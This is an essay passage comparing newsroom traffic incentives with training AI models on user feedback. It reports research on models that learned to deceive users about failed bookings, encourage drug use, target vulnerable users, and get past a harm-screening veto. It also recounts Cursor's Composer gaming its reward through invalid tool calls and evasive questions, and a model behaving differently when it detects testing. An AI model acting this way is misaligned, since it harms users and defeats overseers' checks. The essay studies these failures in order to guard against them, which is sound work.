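The evidence from platforms is better than the evidence from newsrooms. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found less misinformation in users' feeds, and Google measured the effect of showing people fewer poor ads. Both companies changed the software that chose what people saw, which is much closer to changing a model's reward than to managing a newsroom. The second premise is therefore best supported for practices that resemble an AI company's own tools, and least supported for those that depend on a newsroom's culture.

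### What reporters bring to the job

The phrase "the same kind of pressure" is a problem in the third premise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person working on the same terms would walk around the vase, because if they broke it they might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these unwritten obligations implied terms, and argue that human contracts would not work without them.

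Gawker relied on unstated rules even when it told writers to chase traffic. For two weeks in 2012, it assigned one writer a day to do nothing else. According to Petre's essay for Nieman Lab, the editor banned photo galleries and pornographic or racist posts but otherwise let those writers post whatever they thought would attract visitors. He apparently saw no need to ban made-up news, such as a false report of a celebrity's death.

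Suppose instead that a newsroom's writers are fluent but have never read a newspaper, and all they know about good journalism is which stories people clicked on yesterday. The site fills up with rubbish, and the editor tries the usual remedies. Hiding the traffic figures leaves the writers with no idea what to do, so they carry on with whatever worked last. A flat salary removes their reason to chase clicks but gives them nothing else to aim for. If the editor switches to reading time, they soon believe that good journalism is whatever held people's attention yesterday. A veto stops the worst stories, but the editor's rejections are then the writers' only lessons in journalism, so they learn which stories the editor lets through.

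Reporters at the Times could also judge their work by whether it made the front page, and even the Paris writers who fixated on traffic had some idea of good journalism. Writers in the imaginary newsroom have no standard besides the metrics, so someone has to teach them another before any of the restraints can help.

An AI assistant differs somewhat from these writers because the text it learned from includes a great deal of good journalism and advice. Training on user satisfaction then repeatedly adjusts its habits toward whatever satisfies users. The important question is how quickly this training overrides what the assistant learned from that text.

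Real reporters can change in the same direction, though more slowly. Petre found that editorial judgement at Gawker had come to depend on what staff had learned about their readers from past traffic, so they saw a move away from traffic as a threat to that judgement.

A reward can also change more of a model than the behaviour it targets. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward also behaved worse on separate alignment tests, while models that never learned to do so did not. The decline was much smaller when the training prompts presented the exploit as acceptable. Gawker did something similar when it gave traffic-chasing its own crude job title. The label did not stop the gaming in either case. When the researchers tried teaching a model the same idea through written documents, its answers to questions changed, even under hostile questioning,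 but it was not protected from the decline in the same way. A company should therefore be wary of assuming that a model will act on a standard because it can state that standard.

### Training a model on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how fast a reward can override a model's existing habits. The researchers started with a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process several times.

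In one setting, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The other two settings involved advice about a risky choice and questions about politics. In all four, the researchers set up the simulated users so that a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a proper one.

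Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged people to take drugs. It told people that failed bookings had gone through, or discouraged them from travelling by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

In the setting with personal problems, the researchers then made only some users reward bad advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant, while those of the other users implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the researchers removed references to gullibility from the descriptions.

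A reporter can't tailor a story to each reader. Everyone who opens it reads the same words, so a writer who wants to exploit lonely readers must also face the reaction of all the others. A model writes each answer for one person, often after that person has described their troubles at length.

Targeting also makes averages unreliable. Suppose answers to the susceptible 2% of users become 40% less helpful and nothing changes for anyone else. Average helpfulness falls by only 0.8%, so the new version would pass a guardrail that allows a 1% loss, however large the test. Williams and colleagues found this problem with public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

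### What happened when the researchers added safeguards

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in conversations about personal problems, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

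The other was a veto, in which a second model read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful, so high user ratings could no longer reinforce them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best everywhere. With the booking tool, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, which the second model was less likely to detect. As with the editor in the imaginary newsroom, the assistant had learned what would get past the veto.

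One version of the veto also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. That didn't solve the problem either, because a penalty works only on conversations that the judge flags as harmful, and the judge was missing the subtle ones.

These results show that this can happen but not how often. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the models were small and are now two years old. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky choices unrealistic, but they point out that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users give ratings that reward harm.

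There is some evidence that such users exist and that a model could recognise them. Sharma and colleagues found that real conversations with Claude more often had the potential to distort someone's beliefs or actions when the signs of vulnerability or dependence were more severe. Some people described several crises at once, and some asked whether they should shower or eat first. A model could use those details to treat these users differently. But the Anthropic reward model that Sharma's team tested didn't favour disempowering answers the way users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did, so training with a reward model like that should be less risky than training directly on the ratings.

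Current models can adapt to a person's weaknesses when given a reason. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants, sometimes with a hidden sales goal. In one test, a customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, one model recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, the same model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so.

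Across the nine open models, a plain instruction to promote the goal raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were, if anything, safer than those who knew a lot.

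The models in this study got their goal from an instruction, not from training on ratings, so the study doesn't show that user feedback would produce the same behaviour. It does show that models already have the ability, which a reward could strengthen. One recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most about 2% of replies, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

### Cursor trains a model on live users

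Cursor makes a programming tool with its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains that model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests that it hasn't got worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

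In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest and the company gives no margins of error, but code that users keep is a better sign of useful work than a heart or a thumbs-up.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls. The model has to call a tool to edit a file or run a command, and Cursor had been discarding any example in which the call was invalid. Discarded examples couldn't count against the model, so it learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

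The other habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, and it changed the reward before that rate collapsed.

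The Kenyan freelancers who wrote less under pay per click may have been responding to risk in a similar way to Composer. Composer couldn't stop answering, but it could avoid the part of the job where it might fail. The experience with people was a useful guide here, even though a model doesn't need to earn a living.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes gaming the reward riskier but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but programmers who need working code will complain when it cheats, so each attempt becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for programming, where Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour and broken code is hard to ignore. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. For an assistant giving advice about a marriage, it is unclear whether the reward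 does capture this, because a flattered user doesn't complain about the flattery.

Fixing two loopholes didn't end the problem. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that when the company trained a later version with 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, it again found unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable. Both earlier fixes had depended on somebody working out exactly what the model was doing.

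### What a company can do with a model but not with a reporter

So far, the differences between models and people mostly seem to make models harder to restrain. One difference is that models can try far more answers. If the batch size that Han and colleagues give for Meta's experiment refers to prompts, training covered 10,000 batches of 128 prompts with four answers each, or about five million answers. At the rate of the Kenyan writers on a flat fee, one person would need more than 20,000 years to write as many articles. A writer who stumbled on a trick twice in a hundred articles might put its success down to luck. At the same rate, the trick would turn up about 100,000 times in training, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

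The company has some large advantages, however. No editor can employ the same reporter at three rates of bonus and compare the results, as Meta did with three weights on hearts. When GPT-4o began flattering people, OpenAI went back to an earlier version in about a day. Gawker couldn't give its writers back the instincts they had before the leaderboard. (Going back doesn't repair the reward, so a company that retrains from the earlier version with the same reward should expect the same problem.)

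Developers can also check for the risk of sycophancy before training starts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. To test for this, developers can sample a few hundred answers to each prompt in a set, take the top-scoring ones, and count how many give in to a user who is wrong. In the example with three answers, this check would have exposed the trick, which made up 2% of all answers but all of the top-scoring ones.

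Tests before release may not show how a model will behave in use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that the model can sometimes detect whether it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there. Reporters also behave better when their editor is watching, but an editor can at least read what they publish.

Because of these advantages, an AI company doesn't have to assume the fourth premise is true. It can draw ideas from what happened in newsrooms and test most of them on a small model within weeks. The weak evidence for the second premise is therefore less of a problem for an AI company training a model than it would be for another newspaper.

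### Managing the staff

The people who build and release models are much more like journalists than the models are. They have salaries, ambitions and colleagues whose opinion matters to them, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory applies to them directly. If a company promotes employees for raising approval or daily use, they will put less effort into work that doesn't affect those numbers, such as investigating a vague complaint about the model's tone.

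Gawker's experience suggests looking beyond the official bonus, because the real incentive there was the threat of losing one's job. At an AI company, employees who own shares gain from growth whatever their personal targets, and a team whose release is blocked may lose months of work. Removing user approval from the bonus scheme would leave both pressures in place.

The staff of an AI company could be harder to restrain from chasing metrics than reporters. Journalists had generations to develop a shared idea of good work before anybody could count clicks, so they had a standard to defend. Nobody has designed assistants for long enough to develop a similar tradition. Written rules for a model's behaviour can fill part of the gap, as long as staff can cite them to oppose a popular release.

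These lessons transfer most directly, but many of them rest on interviews and company histories, because hardly anyone has run experiments on how newsrooms or AI companies manage their staff. A company could start by comparing teams with and without approval targets, using reviewers who don't know which team produced each model.

### Shaping the model

Whether a practice carries over to training depends on why it worked. Lowering the incentive carries over well because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. But in a model, the incentive's effect also depends on how long training runs. In the example with three answers, the score never changed, and more rounds of training alone turned an improvement into a very bad result. A company that lowers the weight on approval and then trains for four times as long may gain nothing.

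The lesson about vetoes applies to models only if the veto is kept out of training. If people reject a finished version and the company starts again, the next version is trained with little information about how to get past them. But a filter that rejects thousands of conversations during training, as in the booking experiment, in effect gives the model practice at getting past it. Developers can still use such a filter, but they also need a separate check that isn't used in training to find out what the model has learned to do instead.

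Guardrails have to cover groups of users as well as the average. A company could write pairs of test conversations that differ only in one detail, such as whether the user is anxious or calm, much as Jiang and colleagues did, and reject any version of the model that gives worse advice to the anxious user. This would catch targeting that an average hides, but only of the weaknesses that the test writers thought to include.

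Hiding the rater's identity from a model might limit what it can exploit, although hiding traffic figures from it would achieve nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common. With a thumbs-up button, the rater is the user, who may have just told the model what they are afraid of. A company could have strangers rate conversations about personal problems and keep the users' own ratings out of the reward, but the strangers would miss some of what only the user knows. For a question about a spreadsheet, where there is less to exploit, the user's own rating is probably worth the risk.
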